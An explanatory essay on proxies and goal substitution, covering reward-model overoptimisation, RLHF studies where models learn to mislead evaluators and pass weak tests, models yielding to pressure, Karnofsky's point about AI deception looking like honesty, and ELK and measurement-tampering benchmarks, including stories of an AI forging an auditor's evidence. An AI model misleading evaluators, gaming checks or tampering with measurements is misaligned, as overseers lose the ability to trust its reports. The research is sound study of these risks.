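Nguyen's book asks why scores can make work dull yet make games so enjoyable. His answer, according to *The Score*, an episode of the design podcast 99% Invisible, is that players accept a game's definition of success only for a while and can discard it if they don't like it. He separates achievement players, who want to win, from striving players, who adopt the goal of winning so that they can have an interesting struggle. Institutions rarely give people the freedom to discard a score. In Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he says he worries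 about people who stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them.

This allows a more enthusiastic kind of controlled use than the 2024 paper describes. An official could pursue a target wholeheartedly for three months, much as a striving player tries to win, provided she then stops and asks what pursuing it achieved.

An employee can't abandon her targets as freely as a player can quit a game, because she may lose her job. Nguyen suggests keeping an ironic distance from them, like a writer who wants subscribers only as a way to communicate and would give some up to write something better. Where people control a score, he suggests redesigning it, and he now has students in one of his classes design their own grading system.

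People who keep an ironic distance from a score may preserve their own values without protecting the outcome, as many of the officers who reported body counts in Vietnam did. Changing who set the score would have done more to protect the outcome.

### A model of pursuing part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference, uses a mathematical model to address how much damage a captured principal will do, which Nguyen's argument does not show. In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and the principal's true utility rises whenever any of them rises. Every attribute draws on limited resources, so only states that those resources can support are possible. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The AI agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of the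 attributes, and it raises that proxy as far as it can.

Their first result is that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

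"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020) illustrates its model with a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. But community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers ask the agent to maximise only revenue and engagement. The agent raises these to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to their minimum values. If those minimums are zero, true utility is about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility climbs at first, levels off, then drops quickly and ends below its starting point, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

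### What three officials would see

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines when a proxy does this kind of harm. Following earlier writers, he calls it proxy failure. His main example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can fall below zero. True value is *x* + *y*. The resource limit is that 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20, so each extra unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

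At the point (3, 3), the world uses 8 + 8 = 16 of its 20 units of resources. An agent that maximises *x* must end with *y* at zero, where 2ʸ is 1. That leaves 19 units for *x*, which can therefore reach about 4.25. The model does not fix the route, but the agent might first spend the spare resources and then give up beauty one unit at a time:

| Stage | *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
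| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources go to *x* | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| *y* falls to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| *y* falls to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| *y* falls to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first and then falls well below where it started. The trades also get worse, and giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness.

True value is 4 at the starting point (2, 2). If the agent again spends the spare resources first, *x* rises to 4 while *y* stays at 2, and true value reaches 6. The agent then follows the last two steps of the table, and true value falls to 4.25. This is slightly higher than at the start, but the gain would have been eight times as large if the agent had stopped when *x* reached 4.

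A principal who has adopted *x* as her goal sees it rise from 3 to 4.25 in the first project and from 2 to 4.25 in the second. Cole would therefore call both projects successful and consider the second more impressive. She would not change her opinion of either if she learned that true value had fallen from 6 to 4.25 in the first and risen from 4 to 4.25 in the second, because she no longer judges projects by their beauty.

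Boyd still wants both attributes. If he assumes beauty has stayed the same, he will believe the true value is 7.25 in the first case and 6.25 in the second, but it is 4.25 in both. He would be unhappy to learn this in either case, and more so in the first.

Ames could do better than Boyd without measuring beauty if she knew the resource limit. She could work out that an *x* of 4.25 uses 19 of the 20 units and leaves only enough for a *y* of zero. She could then infer from a very high reading on the proxy that something else had been lost. Real principals seldom know their limits so exactly. Nobody can say, for example, how much safety a police budget will buy. But when a result looks too good for the money spent, principals still have a reason to find out what was given up to get it.

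### Neth's objections to compactness

Neglecting an attribute can still leave the world better off, as the start from (2, 2) shows, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed a further condition, compactness, to prove that harm is guaranteed. For any level of true utility, the set of states that reach that level and stay within the budget, ignoring the floors for now, must be compact. This means that the set contains its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings true utility below the chosen level.

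They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for incomplete proxies to cause arbitrarily large losses of utility. If it holds, an agent optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility to or below any given level, provided that the minimum value of a missing attribute is low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the agent would raise happiness to about 4.32 and leave a total of about −5.7.

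Neth thinks the condition is too weak because of that proviso. His example satisfies compactness, yet an agent that starts from (2, 2) leaves the world slightly better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem describes what would happen if the floors were lower, which they may not be. One reviewer had read the result similarly in NeurIPS's published reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), summarising it as roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad state exists.

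Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −100, the set of feasible states with utility of at least −100 includes those in which beauty falls without end, so the set is not compact. But a limit on how bad things can get does not make proxies safe. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with an S-shaped function of the same sum that always stays between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states in the same order, and an agent that starts from (3, 3) still ends up somewhere worse, even though compactness fails.

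### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that every possible state that maximises true utility has at least one attribute missing from the proxy above its floor. An agent that maximises the proxy drives all the missing attributes to their floors, so it cannot reach such a state. The example meets this condition because happiness and beauty are both about 3.32 in the best state, for a total of about 6.64.

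A principal who would settle for an improvement may not much mind missing the best possible state. The Actual Balance condition therefore compares the result with the present. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, an agent that keeps maximising the proxy will eventually leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing.

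The Actual Balance condition correctly separates the two starting points, holding at (3, 3) and failing at (2, 2). The best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, less than the 6 available at (3, 3) but more than the 4 available at (2, 2). A principal with more to lose has more reason to worry about a proxy, while one who starts from a poor state with plenty of spare resources may benefit from a proxy for some time.

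These conditions also require less precision about value. Compactness can hold on one utility scale and fail on another that ranks every state in the same order, whereas Actual Balance depends only on the ranking. Actual Balance therefore suits a goal such as safety, because officials can often tell that one year was safer than another but not by how much.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It states that completely losing some attribute the proxy omits would be worse than the present, and the earlier result is that a persistent agent will cause that loss. Whether both apply to a real case is a factual question. For example, reported crime omits residents' willingness to call the police, and a city where nobody called would almost certainly be worse than most cities today. It is less certain that an AI system would eliminate that willingness before a budget ran out or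 a newspaper noticed. Neth's results describe the long run without specifying how long it takes. The basic model also has no uncertainty and assumes that only the agent changes the world.

He is particularly concerned about AI for two reasons. Developers often optimise AI systems heavily in training, which brings the systems closer to failure, and a system used worldwide can do more harm than one person with a bad target.

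### Correcting the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed how a principal could benefit from an incomplete proxy by changing it. In one version, the principal regularly inspects the world and tells the agent to improve whichever attributes currently add the most true utility for the resources they use. If the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between inspections, every step is an improvement. If it also keeps the unmentioned attributes constant, and the principal always pairs the most valuable attribute with the least valuable, the process leads to the best possible state.

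Neth points out that this requires the principal to measure every attribute, which the proxy was meant to avoid. He suggests a more modest strategy of stopping the agent as soon as things start to get worse, looking for a better proxy, and trying again. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to get, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. An institution may also have legal reasons to keep a target that has stopped working.

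His framework can be used to estimate the value of better information. Maximising *x* yields 4.25, while the best state yields 6.64, so a principal should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 units of value to discover and pursue the true goal. This holds even when starting from (2, 2), where maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing.

All these remedies depend on a principal who still wants the original outcome. The model treats true utility as fixed, so it cannot represent Cole's change of goal. It can show that her new goal produces a worse world by her old standard or the residents'. It is harder to apply to a successor who never had another standard, although the residents' loss is the same.

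Neth believes his results explain why value capture is often bad, but they support a different objection from Nguyen's. On Nguyen's account, a step counter could harm someone even if she gave up nothing else she valued to walk more, because she might never discover that she would have loved climbing.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

Developers of language models can watch proxy failure happen. They ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a "reward model" to predict such choices, and then adjust the language model to score highly on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 study of this process by Leo Gao and two colleagues. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they knew the true score as well as the proxy's. As the language model moved away from its original behaviour, the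 true score first rose, roughly in proportion to the square root of a standard measure of the distance, and then fell.

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, which the 2023 study did not establish. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the distance the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation adds little and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit, but very slowly.

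They tested the effect of data by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger model as the gold standard. The formula fitted the peak true scores closely, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest models. A version without the square root explained 99.0% for those models but did worse with larger ones. If the formula is right, their 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%. They used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new language model.

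The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and when a system generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score.

A flawed proxy does not always lead to a decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

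The researchers could tell these patterns apart because they had the gold score. Someone who watched only the proxy score in Gao's experiments would have seen it keep rising after true quality had begun to fall.

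## Why the substitution may go unnoticed

A good score can accompany a good outcome or a bad one, so a principal who sees only the score may never find out which occurred. The argument for this uses only Bayes' rule and invented numbers, not studies of real principals.

### What more data can show

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. It multiplies the odds someone gives to a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

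Suppose that Boyd, the official who wants less crime but trusts the reports, is 70% sure that residents still report the same share of offences as before. He gives a 30% chance to the alternative, that the AI system has put people off calling the police, so his odds are 7 to 3. The dashboard then shows that reports have fallen to 300, which had a 20% chance of happening in either case. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, so his odds stay at 7 to 3. If every later figure is also equally likely either way, he should still be 70% sure after watching the dashboard for ten years.

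Boyd would learn more from even an unreliable survey of victims. If residents still report the same share of crimes, crime must have fallen along with reports. Suppose the survey detects a real fall in crime 80% of the time and wrongly finds one 10% of the time when crime hasn't fallen. If it finds no fall, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 2 to 9. Boyd's odds become 14 to 27, so he should be only 34% sure that residents report as they used to.

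Real proxies are usually more informative than this, and some figures are suspiciously good. Suppose a 40% fall in reports had a 10% chance of happening if the system could only prevent crimes, but a 40% chance if it discouraged calls. Boyd's odds would then drop to 7 to 12, or about 37%, so the good news should make him less confident. But he can only reason this way if he has considered that the system might discourage calls. Someone who gives that possibility no chance starts at 100%, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can change that.

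Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, demonstrated that a score can rise regardless of quality. Wu trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training data. With half the pairs swapped, the data contained no information about preferences. A language model then generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of them. According to a model trained on the original data, the reward model trained on half-swapped data did no better than random selection. But the scores it gave the selected answers kept rising as the number of answers grew, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores measure.

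Measuring how accurately a reward model predicts people's choices, a common quality check, was little more helpful. When Wu swapped 10% of the pairs, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would think worth investigating.

### Why a changed standard is harder to notice

A survey could show that Boyd's belief about crime is wrong. Cole now uses "safety" to mean few reports, so she can accept the survey's results and still call the year a success. She would notice the change only if she compared her present standard with her old one, and she may have little reason or opportunity to do so.

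She still uses the word "safety" in her speeches. If hers is a case of application capture, she means it sincerely, and even a careful listener might not notice a difference. The city's contract with the AI system's supplier probably mentions reported crime, because a lawyer can verify it, and the wider aim may never have been written down. Officials also leave, and their successors have no memory of the earlier standard.

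The annual review doesn't reveal the substitution either, because it checks whether the city met its target, and the city did. If Boyd's mistaken belief lets crime get worse, something may eventually prompt him to investigate, such as a run of burglaries on his own street. Cole is less likely to be disappointed because her new standard no longer counts unreported burglaries as failures, so she could review the system honestly every year and approve it every time.

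These are reasons to expect a changed standard to last longer than a false belief, but nobody appears to have measured the difference. Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether people notice when someone misreports a preference they have just expressed.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which they preferred. Sometimes they secretly swapped the faces and asked people to explain a choice they had not made. According to Wu, people detected only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people caught between a third and a half of the changes.

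Wu tried the same trick with the kind of comparisons used to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 let all four swaps pass. One person had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

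The participants may not have cared much which answer won. Their choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and people probably forget weak preferences more easily than strong ones. Participants who didn't object may also have noticed the swaps. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of them, and nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In either case, a company that collects such choices would record the wrong preference, much as the American headquarters in Vietnam received inflated body counts from officers who knew the counts were wrong.

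The swaps directly produced a mistaken belief about the participants' own earlier choices. Participants presumably still wanted to pick the better answer, but a mistaken belief about a preference can change the preference. Wu cites experiments in which people later favoured the faces they wrongly thought they had chosen, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. These experiments are some of the best evidence that people's preferences can change without their noticing. However, they concern tastes and votes over a short period, and the experimenters deliberately misinformed people. A dashboard headed "Our goal: 10% fewer reports" might have a similar effect on officials who never set that goal, but nobody has tested this.

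An AI system may remember what its principal originally wanted better than the principal does, but some models accept false claims about even their own earlier choices. Wu told fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some relied on being able to see their written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when its reasons were still in the conversation and 51.7% when they were not.

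Pressure was much more effective than misinformation. In another version, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A system like that might keep an accurate record of the city's original goal and then abandon it as soon as Cole disagreed.

### Answers trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training makes answers more accurate or just more convincing.

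In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it and could write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model's output came from before or after the training.

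| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so they were not being lazy. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original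 model's program failed quickly when the evaluator tested it, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

These evaluators were in Boyd's position, because they wanted the correct answer and wrongly thought they had it. Wen and colleagues warned that developers could make the same mistake, since spot checks will not reveal errors that also fool the checker.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe trying to build on the experiment and becoming suspicious when their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the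 passage. After they restored the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original problem, in which the score rose while accuracy fell, also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, so the missing text may not fully explain the problem. They still think that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They object only to treating this experiment as good evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

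In a section of Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. If so, the experiment is more informative about hidden outcomes than about ordinary training. The language model learned to sound right when the reward model could not identify the correct answer and the language model often couldn't either. When both had the full text, answering correctly was an effective way to score well.

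*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another case in which approval rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Again, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the people or programs that gave them had stopped valuing accuracy or just failed to spot the problem.

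### Developers who thought AI saved them time

People can also misjudge AI when nobody has trained it to impress them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

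The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

One possible reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. AI makes the work feel easier, but it might do so whether or not the work is faster, in which case the feeling is almost no evidence of a speedup (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The trial was not designed to settle this. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the researchers, about the gap between belief and measurement, and Rush said their work "does not fully speak to" that question.

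The gap is good evidence that the developers held a mistaken belief, but nothing in the result suggests that their goal changed. To look for such a change, the researchers could have told the developers their actual times and watched what they did next. Even then, a developer who kept using a slower tool might have decided that easier work was worth the extra minutes.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). In the raw results, AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), so both intervals include no effect (METR,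 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the researchers think the true benefit was probably larger.

The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks from the study that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects because they were harder to "legibilize" than well-defined tasks. An experiment meant to check people's impressions can therefore end up measuring only the work that is easiest to describe.

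Many developers seem to have believed throughout that AI made them faster. For the original group, this was probably false in early 2025 but may well have become true by 2026, as the tools improved. They could not have known from their impressions alone when this changed.

Researchers can avoid selective tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A study like this could also compare the help people think they get from a model with the help they actually get.

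### Time saved and value gained

A survey by METR (2026) bears more directly on how people mistake a proxy for a goal. METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed of their work and its value to them, their team or their managers. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had noticed that people often think about speed when asked about value. For instance, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, and count that as a huge gain even though the project hardly needed the display.

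Someone who judged success by time saved would have adopted a proxy as their goal. But most respondents could apparently distinguish time saved from value when asked about each separately, since their answers about value were lower. They might still forget the difference on an ordinary working day, when nobody asks about it.

METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Seven people claimed, in answer to two or more questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR found public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group surveyed. METR tentatively thinks they had learned from its earlier trial to distrust their impressions, though they may have overcorrected or been doing different work. If the first explanation is right, information reduced the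 error, as it would for Boyd.

### Taking value judgements from an assistant

An assistant can change people's goals more directly when they ask it what they should care about. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for exchanges that might distort users' view of reality, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Claude sometimes passed firm moral judgement on people who were not there to give their side, and sometimes wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

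Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm. A company that judged its assistant by those ratings would count some of the worst conversations among its best and have no reason to examine them further.

The study identifies opportunities for values to change but cannot establish that they did. Someone who asks whether to forgive a friend may have already decided and want support, or may ignore the advice the next day. The transcripts do not record what users valued beforehand or months later. Researchers would need to ask users at both times and compare them with similar people who had discussed the problem with someone else or with no one.

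### Whether small failures will give warning

Optimists about AI safety often argue that small failures will come before large ones. If a powerful system would fail for some reason, weaker systems should fail earlier for the same reason and do less damage. People will notice these failures, work out the cause and fix it.

Researchers did find several of the errors above, which supports this view. METR discovered the developers' mistake with only 16 participants, and Chandna's team found the shortened passages because a model kept giving the same answer. But each discovery depended on someone who could compare the score with something else, and could take a long time. Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings for training language models. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the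 data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Sceptics also doubt that people will fix the cause. Suppose a newspaper reveals that residents of the invented city have stopped calling because nobody comes. The council orders the AI system to send an officer to every call within an hour, and reports recover. The system still scores better when people report less, so it may find another way to discourage them, such as having officers ask so many questions that victims regret calling. The council would have fixed only one symptom but might reasonably believe it had solved the problem.

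A proxy can also work well while a system is weak and fail only once the system is capable enough to find ways around it. Years of good experience would then give people false confidence. Optimists reply that decision-makers will have learned from earlier cases, such as recommendation systems that pursued clicks, and will want good reason to think the next system is different. That seems plausible for developers who study such cases, but less so for a council that buys one patrol system every ten years.

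Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) explains why even a careful fix may look better than it is. Carmakers can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident. But suppose developers catch an AI system deceiving them, change its training and then catch it less often. The system may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when someone would catch it. Any of these changes would reduce the number of incidents they catch, so the lower number gives them little evidence about which one occurred. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and appeared unusually clean while hiding his drug use.

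Karnofsky adds three reasons for doubt. A system that behaves well while people control it might act differently once it could take control itself. The systems available for study may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, though he expected this to be temporary. And systems far more capable than humans may be so unfamiliar that earlier safety methods stop working. He is mainly worried about AI that develops its own aims, which goal substitution does not require. But the Armstrong problem applies to any system that improves a number in ways its principal cannot see. One remedy he suggests, random checks in which people make an extra effort to find the right answer, also resembles an outcome audit.

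The optimists' argument is weakest when the standard has changed, because people have to see a failure before they will fix it. A warning would then have to reach someone who still held the old standard and had the power to act, such as voters or a new mayor.

### Looking for a change that nobody reports

As with the missing moment of agreement in Christiano's account, it is easy to overclaim about a change that nobody notices. Officials' contentment is not evidence of goal substitution if they would be equally content without it.

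A written record could supply some evidence. Before the city started using its AI system, it could ask officials to judge a few hypothetical years, including one in which reports fall by 40% but the number of offences stays the same, and to write down their reasons. Five years later, it could give the same cases to the officials then in office, without showing anyone the earlier answers. Choice blindness is a good reason to use sealed answers rather than ask people what they used to think.

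Suppose that 18 of 20 officials call that year a failure the first time, and only 9 of 20 do so the second time. The city's standard has changed, although perhaps no individual official's has. If eight of the original officials are still there and seven of them call it a failure, only two of the twelve newcomers do, and most of the change came from turnover. The written reasons would help show whether the newcomers had considered the old goal and rejected it or had never thought about it.

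Invented cases are a weak test because officials can guess which answer sounds better. Someone affected by application capture might also give the old answer sincerely and still reward low reports at work. Asking officials to choose a commander for promotion from real files containing both reports and survey results would reveal more.

An experiment could go further by randomly giving some officials a dashboard that shows only reports and others one that also includes a survey of victims. After a year, both groups would receive the same complete information about a new set of districts and judge which had done well. If the first group had only been misinformed, as Boyd is, its judgements should quickly match the second group's. If its members kept favouring districts with few reports and many offences, a mistaken belief about crime could not explain it. Habit might explain it for a while,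 so the researchers would have to ask again some months later.

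## Checking outcomes independently of the AI's report

Boyd trusts the police reports, so he can learn that he is wrong only if information about crime reaches him some other way. The AI system that directs the patrols may have some of that information. For instance, it might predict few calls from a neighbourhood next month because residents there have given up on the police. If officials could get the system to report such things honestly, they might not need to survey anyone.

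### The guarded diamond

Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its calculations but that does not appear in its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the AI system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking ones. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they can judge them only by the video. A sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and then feeds the camera a false picture looks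 just as good as one that stops the thief.

But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the false picture. Developers could therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't tell.

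Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" states what the predictor has worked out. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
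| The thief takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training data can't include such cases because nobody could label them correctly. So training doesn't guarantee that developers will get the direct translator. If the people who label the easy cases make mistakes, the human simulator will even score higher, because it copies the mistakes. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are flawed.

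If Boyd asked how many offences the city had last year, a direct translator would give the system's best estimate, perhaps close to 1,000. A human simulator would say 600, because that is what Boyd would conclude from the reports, and its answer would make him more confident without telling him anything new. Even a direct translator could report only what the system had worked out, and a system trained only on police reports may have no estimate of unreported offences.

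Installing more cameras is one alternative. Christiano and his co-authors thought this sensible but insufficient, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every camera. They also disliked adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that was supposed to guard it. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. A city with an ordinary patrol planner probably doesn't need such a method, and it might learn most of what it wants to know from a single independent measurement.

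The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, held a contest for solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers could differ for an irrelevant reason, so passing this test would not prove it was honest.

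### Tests for hidden knowledge and tampering

In 2021 Christiano and his co-authors hoped to make significant progress towards a solution within a year, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. Later researchers have found good evidence that models contain information they do not report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises several such findings, including that a model's internal activity can help predict whether a claim it generates is true even when the text is misleading. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret better than simple baselines did.

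In those experiments, the researchers could check the auditor's guess because they knew the secret, but a principal who faces an opaque outcome can't do this. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a situation closer to the principal's. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes several measurements show success when the outcome has not occurred. The paper presents four sets of examples of this and tests whether a detector can separate real successes from fake ones without correct answers for the difficult cases.

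One set consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. Each program ends by measuring whether the vault's contents are as shiny and as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a description of the vault. In some programs, the diamond is gone but other lines of code make all three measurements positive. Another set consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about AI systems with a profit target. In some stories, the AI system fools an auditor by forging the bank's website.

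A promising technique starts from cases where the measurements disagree. If the vault's contents seem hard enough but not shiny enough, something has probably interfered. The detector learns which patterns in the model's internal activity accompany such disagreements, then looks for the same patterns when all the measurements are positive. This technique did best on the stories but was far from perfect.

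New techniques beat simple baselines on three of the four sets. Roger and colleagues describe the best results on the diamond programs inconsistently, in one place as close to those of a detector trained on the correct answers and in another as well short of them. On the fourth set, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes all its tests is correct, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques. That set is the closest to a problem programmers already face. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

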